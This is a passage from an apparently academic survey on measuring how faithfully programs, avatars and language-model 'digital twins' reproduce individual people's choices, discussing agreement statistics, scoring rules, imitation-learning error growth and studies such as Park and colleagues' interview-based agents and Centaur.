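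An early example is *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004). It uses a game called Colored Trails, in which players cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Players can agree to trade chips, but the agreements aren't binding. 208 computer science students played the game by hand in groups of four, and other students from the same university wrote 11 usable programs to play it.

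People were much more helpful than the programs. In one version of the game, one player already had every chip they needed and could gain little from trading. In that role, 81 percent of the programs neither gave nor received a chip, compared with 11 percent of the people. In another version, everyone needed a chip from someone else. On average, 2.5 of the four people reached the goal, compared with 1.2 of the four programs. The programs were less helpful even though they sent more messages than the people did.

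Grosz and colleagues compared a group of programs with a group of people, and did not include the program writers' own play. People may write programs that are more selfish than they are themselves, but this comparison doesn't show that. Each program also played with three copies of itself, while people played with other people, most of whom were willing to trade. A program that would have accepted a generous offer may never have received one. Replaying one person's game with the program in that seat and the same offers would have separated the program's own choices from the effects of the other players.

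For some purposes, a match between groups is enough. Researchers who build automated negotiators want to know which will do best against people, but testing against people is slow and expensive. Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, tested such negotiators against more than 300 people and more than 50 programs written by students. Again, the people who played had not written the programs.

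Two of the negotiators, KBAgent and QOAgent, discussed either a job contract or a tobacco treaty, each with two possible roles. KBAgent did better than QOAgent against people in all four roles, and against programs in every role except employer. As employer, QOAgent scored higher than KBAgent against programs (466 to 438) but lower against people (417 to 473), so a researcher who had relied on the programs would have chosen the wrong negotiator for that role. Lin and colleagues seem about right to recommend the programs as a first test before a test with people, without suggesting that results against programs could be used to predict how large an advantage would be.

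Elmalech and Sarne (2012) were less optimistic in *Evaluating the Applicability of Peer-Designed Agents in Mechanisms Evaluation*. They compared 31 programs written by students with 150 people from Mechanical Turk. Each buyer, whether a program or a person, had to buy a product from one of eight shops. Buyers knew how likely each shop was to charge various prices, but had to pay a fee to learn the actual price. One shop set its price by one of three methods. The study measured how much buyers spent, how many shops they checked and how much that shop earned.

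This gives nine comparisons between the two groups, and the averages were similar in only three. The longer version of the study, *Evaluating the Applicability of Peer-Designed Agents for Mechanism Evaluation* (2013), counted two averages as different only if the probability of a difference that large by chance was below 0.001. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, one of the three would also have counted as different. A real shop that used the programs to choose its method would have earned less from people than it could have. The method that earned the most from programs assumed that buyers go by average prices, while the one that earned the most from people assumed that buyers weigh the chance of a lower price against the cost of looking.

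Programs and people also differed in individual decisions. In a further experiment with 22 new people, Elmalech and Sarne calculated the best choice at each decision point and counted how often each buyer made it. On average, the programs made it 41 percent of the time and the people 22 percent. The gap was widest in the choice of the first shop. The programs made the best choice there 40 percent of the time and the people only 10 percent, which is worse than picking one of the eight shops at random. People were considerably better at deciding whether to keep looking. A single agreement rate would hide the difference between these two abilities.

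To check whether computer science students are just better shoppers than people on Mechanical Turk, the researchers had 50 other computer science students play by hand with one of the pricing methods. These students spent an average of 23.8, compared with 24.6 on Mechanical Turk, checked about as many shops and produced about the same revenue. Their results were closer to those of the Mechanical Turk players than to those of the programs their fellow students had written. This is fairly good evidence that choices change between playing and programming, though part of the grade for the programs depended on how well they performed, and the students who wrote them may not have been trying to imitate themselves.

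Mash and colleagues wanted programs that matched the whole spread of people's results, not only the average, with the right numbers of cautious and reckless players. They compared 132 student programs with 573 people from Mechanical Turk in eight versions of their three games, using a statistical test for any difference between two distributions. They found no significant difference in six versions. They did find one in blackjack and in one version of the shopping game, and in both of these the students also played differently from the public when they played by hand. They concluded that the method works as long as the people who write the programs behave like the people they are supposed to represent. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than directly measuring how similar the groups were, but the pattern across the eight versions fits their conclusion well.

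Programs that a programmer coded from written descriptions did worse, even though the descriptions came from the population the programs were meant to match. Their results differed significantly from that population's in five of the eight versions. The researchers suggested that programmers may be better at stating their strategies in general terms. The loss of more than half the descriptions may also have contributed, because people whose strategies are clear enough to code are probably not typical players.

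A group of programs can produce the same spread of results as the people who wrote them even if every program follows a different rule from its author. Suppose that half of the players in a blackjack group stop at 15 and half at 17, and that each writes a program with the other half's rule. The programs' results will be spread out just like the players', but every program will choose differently from its author on hands of 15 or 16. Programs that copy their student authors exactly can still misrepresent the public, if the students are more careful than the public. The students in Mash and colleagues' experiment played by hand before they wrote their programs, so the data for comparing each program with its author existed, but the published comparison covers only the groups.

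## How much agreement is evidence: comparable situations, chance and human inconsistency

In the 2008 experiment, each program could receive the same cards or prices that its author had seen. But a trader in a live market never faces the same decision point twice, because the history of trades keeps growing. Daniel and colleagues proposed comparing avatars with their owners in "similar situations" without defining the phrase. So when an avatar and its owner choose differently, a tester can't tell whether the avatar is a bad copy or a good copy in a different situation.

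### Comparable situations

A definition has to start from a list of features, such as the standing bid, the standing ask and the time left. Let f(d) be the values of those features at decision point d. Two decision points d and d′ are comparable, relative to that list, if f(d) = f(d′). A tester who then treats them as interchangeable assumes that

S(a | d) = S(a | d′) for every action a

which means that the person's choice depends on nothing outside the list. This is already a claim about how the person decides, made before anyone has compared a single choice.

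In this example, the buyer accepts an ask up to 5 above the average of the last three trades, while the agent accepts once the gap between bid and ask is 10 or less. The table shows two order books, each listing all the offers open in a market at one moment.

| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 204, 201, 198 | 204, 201, 198 |
| Asks | 212, 215, 219 | 212, 215, 219 |
| Last three trades | 206, 210, 214 | 190, 200, 210 |
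| Buyer's limit | 215 | 205 |
| Buyer | accepts 212 | waits |
| Agent | accepts 212 | accepts 212 |

If the tester's list contains only the prices on offer, the two markets count as the same situation. The buyer then seems to have changed her mind, and the tester may blame her inconsistency for the agent's mismatch in the second market. If the list also includes the last three trades, the markets count as different situations, so her choices are consistent and the mismatch is the agent's error.

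Adding every feature anyone can think of doesn't work either, because ten features with three levels each make 59,049 kinds of situation, and a record of a few hundred choices would contain few repeats. It is better to test the list. The tester keeps the listed features fixed, varies an unlisted one, and checks whether the buyer's choices change more than they do when she sees an identical market twice. If they do, the feature belongs on the list. This test only catches features that the tester already suspected.

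A replay test avoids most of the problem because the agent receives the recorded decision point itself. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, require all decision makers being compared to respond to exactly the same items. They also recommend shuffling the order for each person. Otherwise, two people may make errors on the same late items only because both were tired.

Even an exact replay includes only what the tester recorded. A log of bids and trades omits the loss the buyer made an hour earlier in another market. The tester also can't have her make the same decision again with no memory of the first time, which is a problem when the tester wants to know how consistent she is.

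### Agreement by chance

Two blackjack players who stand on most hands will often agree even if neither pays attention to the cards. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare two people's ratings of the same items:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a player and her program each stand 70 percent of the time and agree on 78 percent of decisions, the average for the blackjack copies in 2008. If their choices were unrelated, both would stand in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of cases and both would draw in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. The expected agreement is therefore 58 percent, and kappa is 0.20 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.48. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets kappa as a rate of copying. A program that copied the player's choice 48 percent of the time, and otherwise chose independently at its usual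 rates, would have the same kappa.

The correction for chance is larger in a market, where traders spend most of their time waiting. If a person and an agent each wait at 95 percent of decision points, they will agree on 90.5 percent by chance. An agreement rate of 92 percent then gives a kappa of only 0.16.

Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare people with image-recognition networks on the same pictures. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the networks' errors overlapped with people's hardly more than chance would predict. The overlap was well beyond chance between people, and even higher between networks. They scored only whether each answer was right or wrong, so someone who took a cat for a dog and someone who took it for a car counted as agreeing. To detect such differences, a tester of replicas should compare the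 actions themselves.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish between judging cases differently and favouring one answer more often. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that kappa falls when one decision maker is more accurate than the other or leans more towards one answer, and attributes part of the low overlap between people and networks to this. Suppose the blackjack program judges every hand as its author does but is more cautious, so it stands on 90 percent of hands and the author on 70 percent. The two can agree on at most 80 percent of decisions, and the agreement expected by chance is 66 percent, so kappa cannot exceed 0.41. Excess caution is a fault in a copy, but a different one from ignoring the cards, and probably easier to fix. A tester should therefore report how often each of them takes each action, as well as kappa.

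### People who disagree with themselves

Geirhos and colleagues argue that two decision makers with the same strategy must make similar errors, although similar errors do not prove that they share a strategy. The argument works for people who respond to the same item the same way each time, but many people do not.

*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 142 people who picked one lottery from each of 91 pairs twice, about two weeks apart. On average, they reversed just over 29 percent of their choices, but the lottery chosen by the majority changed in only four pairs. A program that reproduced the group's majority choices would therefore have looked very stable compared with any of its members.

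Other experiments give similar figures. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, participants made the same choice in about 80 percent of repeated questions with two options. The figure was 71 percent in *Experience and rationality under risk*, where participants found the repeated questions almost evenly balanced.

Forgetting explains only part of this. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants knew they would get the same question several times in a row. Even so, 71 percent gave different answers, almost always to questions where neither option was clearly better. When participants could pay for a coin flip to decide for them, 29 percent did, so some people randomise on purpose. In another experiment the paper reviews, some participants tended to vary their answers in every type of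 task while others always repeated the same one. A tester therefore has to measure how consistent the particular person is rather than rely on a published average.

Suppose a person faces options A and B and chooses A with probability p, independently each time. The chance that she reverses her choice on a repeat is

P(reversal) = 2p(1 − p)

Kovalenko and colleagues used the share of people choosing the more popular lottery as p, and found that this formula predicted the reversals fairly well. It predicted too many reversals when people were split almost evenly between the two lotteries, because it treats everyone as having the same preferences.

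If she chooses A with probability p = 0.9, she will agree with herself 82 percent of the time when she faces the same choice twice. An agent that copies her perfectly, choosing A at random nine times out of ten, will also agree with her 82 percent of the time. But an agent that always chooses A will agree with her 90 percent of the time, so a tester who ranks the two by agreement will put the wrong one first. If B means selling, for example, the tester will rank an agent that never sells above one that sells as often as she does.

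Kappa doesn't distinguish a perfect copy of a person who randomly chooses A 90 percent of the time from an agent that always chooses A. The agreement expected by chance is 82 percent for the copy and 90 percent for the agent, which is also what each scores, so both get a kappa of zero. The same problem affects the 2008 experiment, where 28 percent of participants used randomisation in their strategies. Averaging over many runs, as Chalamish and colleagues did, doesn't help, because the perfect copy would still score 82 percent.

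An agent can agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself. In the example, she reversed 29 percent of her choices, so her self-consistency is 71 percent, but the highest agreement rate an agent can expect depends on how her uncertainty is spread across the questions. If every question is equally uncertain, she picks her more likely option about 82 percent of the time, and an agent that always picks that option will agree with her at the same rate. If instead she is equally likely to pick either option on 58 percent of the questions and is certain about the rest, no agent can expect to do better than 71 percent. An agent that agrees with her 71 percent of the time may therefore be doing as well as possible, or it may be 11 points short.

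### Scoring probabilities

The remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single actions. The tester runs the agent many times from the same decision point, resetting its memory each time, and records the share q of runs in which it chooses A. The tester then scores q against what the person did, using a proper scoring rule, which gives an agent the best expected score only if its probabilities equal the person's.

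One such rule is the squared error. The score is (1 − q)² if the person chooses A and q² if she chooses B, and lower is better. The expected score works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the person's own randomness, which no agent can remove. The second is zero only when q equals p. Another proper rule, the log score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the action the person took. The table shows three agents and a person who chooses A 90 percent of the time.

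| Agent | Agreement | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A 90 percent of the time | 82% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Always chooses A | 90% | 0.10 | infinite |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both rules rank the faithful copy first. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), on models of individual chess players, reports the share of moves the model predicted correctly and a form of the log score called perplexity, which is e raised to the average log score. For a black-box test the squared error is more practical, because an agent that chooses B once in 200 runs may well never choose it in 100, and its log score would then be infinite the first time the person chose B.

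The difference between 0.09 and 0.10 is small, so a tester would need about 140 decisions to be likely to distinguish it from random variation. The tester needs that many because the question is harder than whether the agent usually does what she usually does.

The person's share of the expected score, p(1 − p), is half her reversal rate, so a tester can estimate that share by asking each question twice, without knowing p for any question. At a reversal rate of 29 percent, a perfect copy would score 0.145. If an agent scores 0.185, the remaining 0.04 is the average squared difference between its probabilities and hers, or a typical error of 20 percentage points.

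### Rival agents

Programs written only to win can closely match their authors' choices, so even a well-measured score is weak evidence of whom an agent resembles until the tester has scored other agents on the same decisions. The tester needs at least three for comparison: one that tries to earn as much as possible, one that acts like an average person, and one that copies somebody else.

In chess research, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) defines success as a family of models, one for each skill level, in which each model predicts players at its own level best and gets worse for both stronger and weaker players. A model that predicted everyone equally well would have learned chess, or how people play in general, but not how novices and experts differ. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) models individual players. Each personal model predicted its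 player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points better, on average, than the best skill-based model. The gain is modest, but the models could identify which of 400 players had played a sample of games. So most of what a chess model gets right about a player is also true of other players at that level, but a small part is specific to that player.

A tester with a short record could easily mistake noise for a gain of this size. Suppose a trader's copy matches 86 of her 100 decisions to accept or wait, and an average-trader program matches 82. The two programs acted alike on 80 of these decisions, which therefore cannot favour either. On the other 20, the copy was right 12 times and the average-trader program 8 times. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 decisions and the same proportions, the split would be 1,200 to 800, which chance could not plausibly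 explain.

The tester can save a lot of effort by running the rivals first and choosing situations in which they act differently. The score on these situations will be lower than in ordinary trading, so the tester should report it alongside a score on ordinary situations. *Methods Matter* (2020) reports that a trading agent with no intelligence routinely outperforms ones based on AI, so a very simple program may work well as the rival that tries to earn the most.

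### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent matches a person on all 300 of a set of independent decisions. If its true rate of disagreement were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when r is 1 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the agent disagrees with the person on no more than about 1 percent of decisions. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 decisions, again with no mismatches.

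Decisions from a single trading session are rarely independent, because a trader who believes that prices are about to fall may act on that belief all afternoon. If the 300 decisions come from ten sessions and only the sessions are independent, finding no mismatches in those ten is still compatible with mismatches occurring in as many as 26 percent of sessions.

The limit also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. If costs jump at one decision point in 500, there is a 55 percent chance that none of the 300 includes a jump. The agent that watches the gap between bid and ask could then match the person on every decision despite its weakness. Extending the test to 3,000 decisions would probably include about six jumps, but adding one jump deliberately would expose the fault much faster.

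Perfect agreement over a long test is suspicious because people are inconsistent. If someone takes her preferred option 90 percent of the time, even the best possible agent has practically no chance of matching her 300 times in a row. An agent that does so has either seen the answers or been tested only on easy decisions. For more realistic results, the tester needs a confidence interval. For example, 78 percent agreement over 300 independent decisions gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 73 to 83 percent for the true rate.

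### Replay, free runs and errors that accumulate

An agent in actual use gets none of the corrections that a replay test makes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a program trained to imitate an expert makes a mistake with probability ε at the decision points the expert reaches, its expected number of mistakes when it acts on its own for T steps can be as high as T²ε.

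After a mistake, the program may reach a situation the expert never encountered, where it has learned nothing useful, and keep making mistakes until the end. If the program errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's path, the chance that it has left that path by step t is at most tε. Adding these chances over all T steps gives a total that grows with the square of T. The table shows the expected number of mistakes for a program that errs 1 percent of the time on the expert's path and always errs after leaving it.

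| Steps | Replay | Free run | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |

Doubling the length doubles the mistakes in the replay but nearly quadruples them in the free run. This near-quadrupling can't continue indefinitely, because there can be at most T mistakes in T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the limit as the smaller of T and εT².

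This is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that the total loss from mistakes grows no faster than in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any of them within a few steps and the program's error rate stays low in the situations its own choices lead to. The Santa Fe market allowed such recovery, because a buyer who overpaid for a unit started the next period with a fresh set of units to buy. In the avatars' market, however, wealth carried over, so an avatar that spent too much too early would have been short of cash for the simulated years that followed.

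Prices may be a harder case than choices between two options. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), imitation errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions vary continuously, even in a stable system. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a rate at which the error doubles with each step. Both results concern control problems such as steering a robot, and the first paper also found that the problem disappears when the expert's demonstrations cover enough situations. Markets need not behave this way, since other traders' offers may well pull a stray price back towards the rest. But a tester who counts bids within 5 percent as matches should check how those small differences add up in a free run.

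Once an agent running freely leaves the person's path, the tester has no human choices to compare with its own, and final profits are a poor substitute. The tester can get those choices by borrowing a step from Ross and colleagues' training method. They let the program act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached, added the answers to the training data and repeated the process. A tester can similarly let the agent trade freely, pause the market at various points and ask the person what she would do there. If the agent agrees with her on 90 percent of decisions on her path but 60 percent on its own path, the replay result was misleading.

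*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, programs that can ask the expert questions do no better than programs that only imitate recorded behaviour. This limits how much the questions can help with training, but it doesn't rule out using them to find where an agent has gone wrong.

### A design for the missing avatar experiment

One way to run the "double experiment" that Daniel and colleagues suggested is with 40 traders in a market under the Santa Fe rules, which leave people time to think.

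1. Everyone trades ten sessions by hand. Then they look at 400 paused markets, each with its full price history on the screen, and say whether they would accept the standing offer or wait. At ten seconds per answer this takes a little over an hour.
2. Two weeks later, they answer the same 400 questions in a different random order. The reversals show how consistent each person is.
3. Half of the traders, chosen at random, write avatars. They may study logs of five of their sessions. The researchers keep back the other five and all the answers about paused markets.
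4. Everyone trades and answers the questions once more. If the traders who wrote avatars have changed more than those who did not, programming has probably changed how they trade.
5. The avatars trade freely. The researchers pause each one at 50 points and ask its owner what to do.

Each owner submits a single avatar with all its numbers fixed, not a family of them.

Half of the 400 paused markets would be an ordinary sample from earlier practice sessions with other people. For the other half, the researchers would choose markets where the rival programs disagree, including some with shocks. One shock, modeled on Smith's experiments, could change the prices assigned to traders. *Methods Matter* explains that this changes supply and demand in the whole market. Other shocks could be a new fee on purchases or a screen with the price history missing. The avatars' authors would know that shocks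 were coming but not which ones.

The rivals would be Kaplan's program from the Santa Fe tournament, a program fitted to the average answers of the other participants, a program that always waits, and the other 19 avatars. Including the other avatars allows a version of the chess test. If the avatars captured nothing personal, about one in 20 would fit its owner better than all the others did. If 15 did, the avatars would clearly have captured something personal about the people who wrote them, even if the average score was unimpressive.

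The researchers would publish the pass mark before anyone traded. A reasonable pass mark would have two conditions. First, on the answers given before the programming, the average squared difference between the avatar's probabilities and the owner's should be below 0.04, even at the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval. Second, the avatar should score better than each of the first three rivals by more than chance would explain. An avatar would have to meet both conditions on the ordinary markets and on the difficult ones, though one that passed only on the ordinary markets could still count as a replica for settled trading.

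The 0.04 limit is a judgement, like the 20 percent tolerance for bets in 2008. A fixed rule would score 0.04 if its owner followed it 80 percent of the time, and someone about to hand over her savings might want a stricter limit. With 200 questions of each kind, the estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.015, so an avatar would usually need a measured difference of about 0.01 to pass. If a trader changed her method between the first two rounds of questions, the test would be too easy, because the researchers would mistake the change for inconsistency and subtract it from the avatar's error. To catch this, they could repeat 40 of the questions within the first round and set aside anyone who was much more consistent within a day than over two weeks.

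## Language-model agents built to stand in for particular people

People can now create an agent to act for them without writing a program. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a "digital twin" as a model built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers usually make one by putting a record of the person, such as an interview or a long survey, into the prompt, the text a language model responds to. They can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on choices people have made. Alternatively, the person can write instructions for a delegate, a language model that negotiates or shops for them.

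The criterion for a match depends on how the agent was made. A twin matches if it gives the person's answers to questions that its makers kept out of the prompt. A fine-tuned model matches if it assigns high probability to the choices people made, and a tester has to check whether the researchers held back people, tasks or both from the training data. Testers should compare a delegate's choices with those its owner would have made in the same negotiation, but most studies of delegates measure something else.

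### Interviews with a thousand people

The best-known agents built to stand in for particular people come from Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised 2026). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For each participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it the same questions.

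The 2024 version became famous for the figure of 85 percent. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, explain that the agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The score is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person's first answers ÷ person's agreement with their own first answers

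If a person repeats 80 percent of her answers and her agent matches 68 percent of them, the agent scores 85 percent (68 divided by 80). Agents given only facts such as age, sex and race scored about 70 percent, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

Dividing an agent's agreement rate by the participants' agreement with their own earlier answers is meant to be fair to the agent, which can't be expected to predict answers that the person would change. But it also makes it easy to overlook how well an agent could do without knowing anything about the person. The 2026 revision, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, reports the figures needed to check this. The second column of the table shows each agreement rate after the division. The third shows how much of the gap each method closes between guessing the sample's most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency.

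| Method | Answers matched | Normalised | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Agent with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer scores 75 percent on the normalised scale, where 100 percent matches a person's own consistency. The interview agents' 87 percent is about halfway between the two, which is a real achievement but less impressive than the score sounds on its own.

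The problem is clearer in the single-question results that Park and colleagues published for the original GPT-4o agents. On one question about the police, the agents matched 94 percent of participants, for a normalised score of 1.0. But the correlation between the agents' answers and the participants' was −0.01, so the agents' answers did not help identify the few dissenters. On marital status, the agents matched 97 percent with a correlation of 0.96, presumably because people mention a husband or wife in a two-hour interview. The normalised score there was 1.02, which means the agents matched people's first answers slightly more often than the people did when asked again.

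Park and colleagues took care to keep the tested answers out of the prompts. When they gave an agent survey answers, they removed the question they were testing, and for the personality questionnaire they removed every question about the same trait. They also checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Even so, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An agent that infers this is using the record well, but it is working out a fact about the person rather than making a decision as the person would.

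How much of a person's survey record researchers remove affects how well an agent matches that person's answers. In a test with 100 participants, GPT-4o agents given survey records matched 64 percent of answers when the records omitted only the tested question, and 60 percent when they omitted the whole block of related questions. Always guessing the most common answer does about as well as the latter in the full sample.

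The revision also corrected errors in the scoring software, which had compared some answers with the wrong question's options and replaced agents' unreadable answers with the participants' own. These corrections lowered the correlation between interview agents and participants on the survey from 0.74 to 0.61, and the participants' correlation with themselves from 0.87 to 0.80. Park and colleagues write that the corrections did not materially change the results. That seems right about which methods work best, but the 0.13 drop in the agents' correlation is considerable.

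The economic games are closest to trading, because participants decided what to do with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Agents given demographic facts had an error of 0.27, those given interviews 0.28, and those given interviews and surveys 0.29. The two-hour interviews about participants' lives therefore did not help predict their choices in these games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The agents' choices were also closer to maximising earnings than the participants' were, and giving the agents more information about each person did not change this.

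### Predicting one person and predicting the average

Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset to make twins easier to test. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, which took almost two and a half hours. They left 88 of the answers out of the twins' prompts. Those 88 questions came from classic experiments on judgement and from a study in which participants decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a given price. Participants later answered the 88 questions again.

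The twins' accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 82 percent for the participants' second answers and 59 percent for random answers. Random answers score this high because the measure gives credit for near misses. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when its person answered 5 scores 83 percent on that question. The twins were more rational than the people. In one experiment, they always chose the option most likely to pay off, while people did so about 30 percent of the time.

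In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants to 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with those of their twin on 164 outcomes. They also tested how the model answered when it had less information about the person. For each outcome, the correlations in the table measure whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

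| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over a prompt with nothing about the person, but did not improve it significantly over the demographic facts alone. It improved the correlation more than the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. With only demographic facts, their twins might both answer 3. With full records, the twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but only the second pair is in the right order. The full-record twins' answers were closer to those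 of the model with an empty prompt than to those of the people they represented.

A useful way to understand this result comes from Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They split a person's answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular response to this question + noise

Suppose traders rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to accept each of two asks, and the average ratings are 70 and 30. One buyer gives ratings of 80 and 20. A program that answers 70 and 30 for everybody is 90 percent accurate about her, and its ratings rise and fall with hers. It is just as accurate about a trader who answers 60 and 40, who differs from the average in the opposite direction. High accuracy therefore shows that the program reproduces which ask people generally prefer, but not that it captures anything specific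 to either trader.

Ahn and colleagues compared published agents with a baseline that gives the average answer of the other participants. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation between people the agents explained once the average answer to each question is subtracted.

| Dataset | Agent's accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
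| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Toubia and colleagues' held-out questions | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Political survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer did better than the agents every time. Ahn and colleagues reviewed the literature and found 52 papers that used such agents' predictions. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done.

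This comparison slightly disadvantages the agents, because the rival used other people's answers to the same question, which wouldn't exist for a situation no one had faced before. The agents' predictions also contained some information specific to the people they represented. When Ahn and colleagues gave each participant in the 19 studies somebody else's predictions, the predictions explained at most 0.04 percent of individual variation, down from 4.4 percent. This is essentially the test proposed for the avatars, in which each avatar has to fit its owner better than the other avatars do. The twins pass it as a group, but by a small margin.

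Human inconsistency can't explain most of the shortfall. Because Toubia and colleagues' participants answered the questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate that 61 percent of the individual variation was stable. The agents explained only about a twelfth of that stable variation. Most of it was in people's particular responses to particular questions. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of this part, while the agent's answer recovered about 10 percent.

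The agents did not use all the predictive information in the records. A simple statistical model explained 15 percent of the individual variation in the same dataset, though it could also learn from other participants' answers to the question. In the 19 studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than the older GPT-4.1 at telling people apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for models that predicted people's personality scores, in many cases from their writing. Many of the predictions stayed close to the population average, and the clearest exception, GPT-4, told individuals apart only in some cases.

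Park and colleagues found that agents given interviews and surveys were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common answer. This may seem to contradict the results above. In a check with 200 participants, the agents agreed with their own person on 73 percent of answers and with an agent that knew nothing about the person on 64 percent, so they were doing more than imitating an average American.

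The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. The General Social Survey covers religion, politics, family and work, which people also talk about in a long interview. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Toubia and colleagues' data. On ten questions about support for government policies, the agents captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation that came from people's particular responses, compared with 0.4 points on the other 29 questions in that comparison. A twin seems to predict its person's answers fairly well when the record contains something closely related to the question, and hardly at all otherwise. A record of a trader's opinions and personality may therefore be of very little help in predicting when that trader would accept an ask.

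Keeping the person's answers out of the prompt doesn't guarantee a fair test either, because the experiment may be described in the language model's training data. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version, so they may have been reproducing the published result in the classic one. New questions help avoid this, as does holding back more than one thing at a time. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), for example, tests a system on people and products that were both absent from its development.

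### Centaur, a model trained on choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on people's choices in psychology experiments rather than on what people say about themselves in surveys. They collected more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, rewrote them as text, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict them.

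The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 percent. They rated predictions by log score, where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64 percent for the choice a participant actually made. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56 percent), and specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57 percent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

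This was a replay test. At each step, Centaur was given the choices the participant had already made and predicted the next one. It could therefore adapt to someone who liked taking risks, even though its training data included nothing from that person. But the average score doesn't show how much of Centaur's accuracy came from adapting to the individual and how much came from general patterns in how people behave in such experiments.

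Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur in free runs. In a game in which players choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, it earned 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8. In another game, some people mostly repeat whichever choice was just rewarded, others plan ahead using what they know about the game, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's runs covered the same range. Covering that range is better than imitating an average player every time, but the researchers compared a population of runs with a population of people and did not check whether a run that started out like a particular planner continued like that planner.

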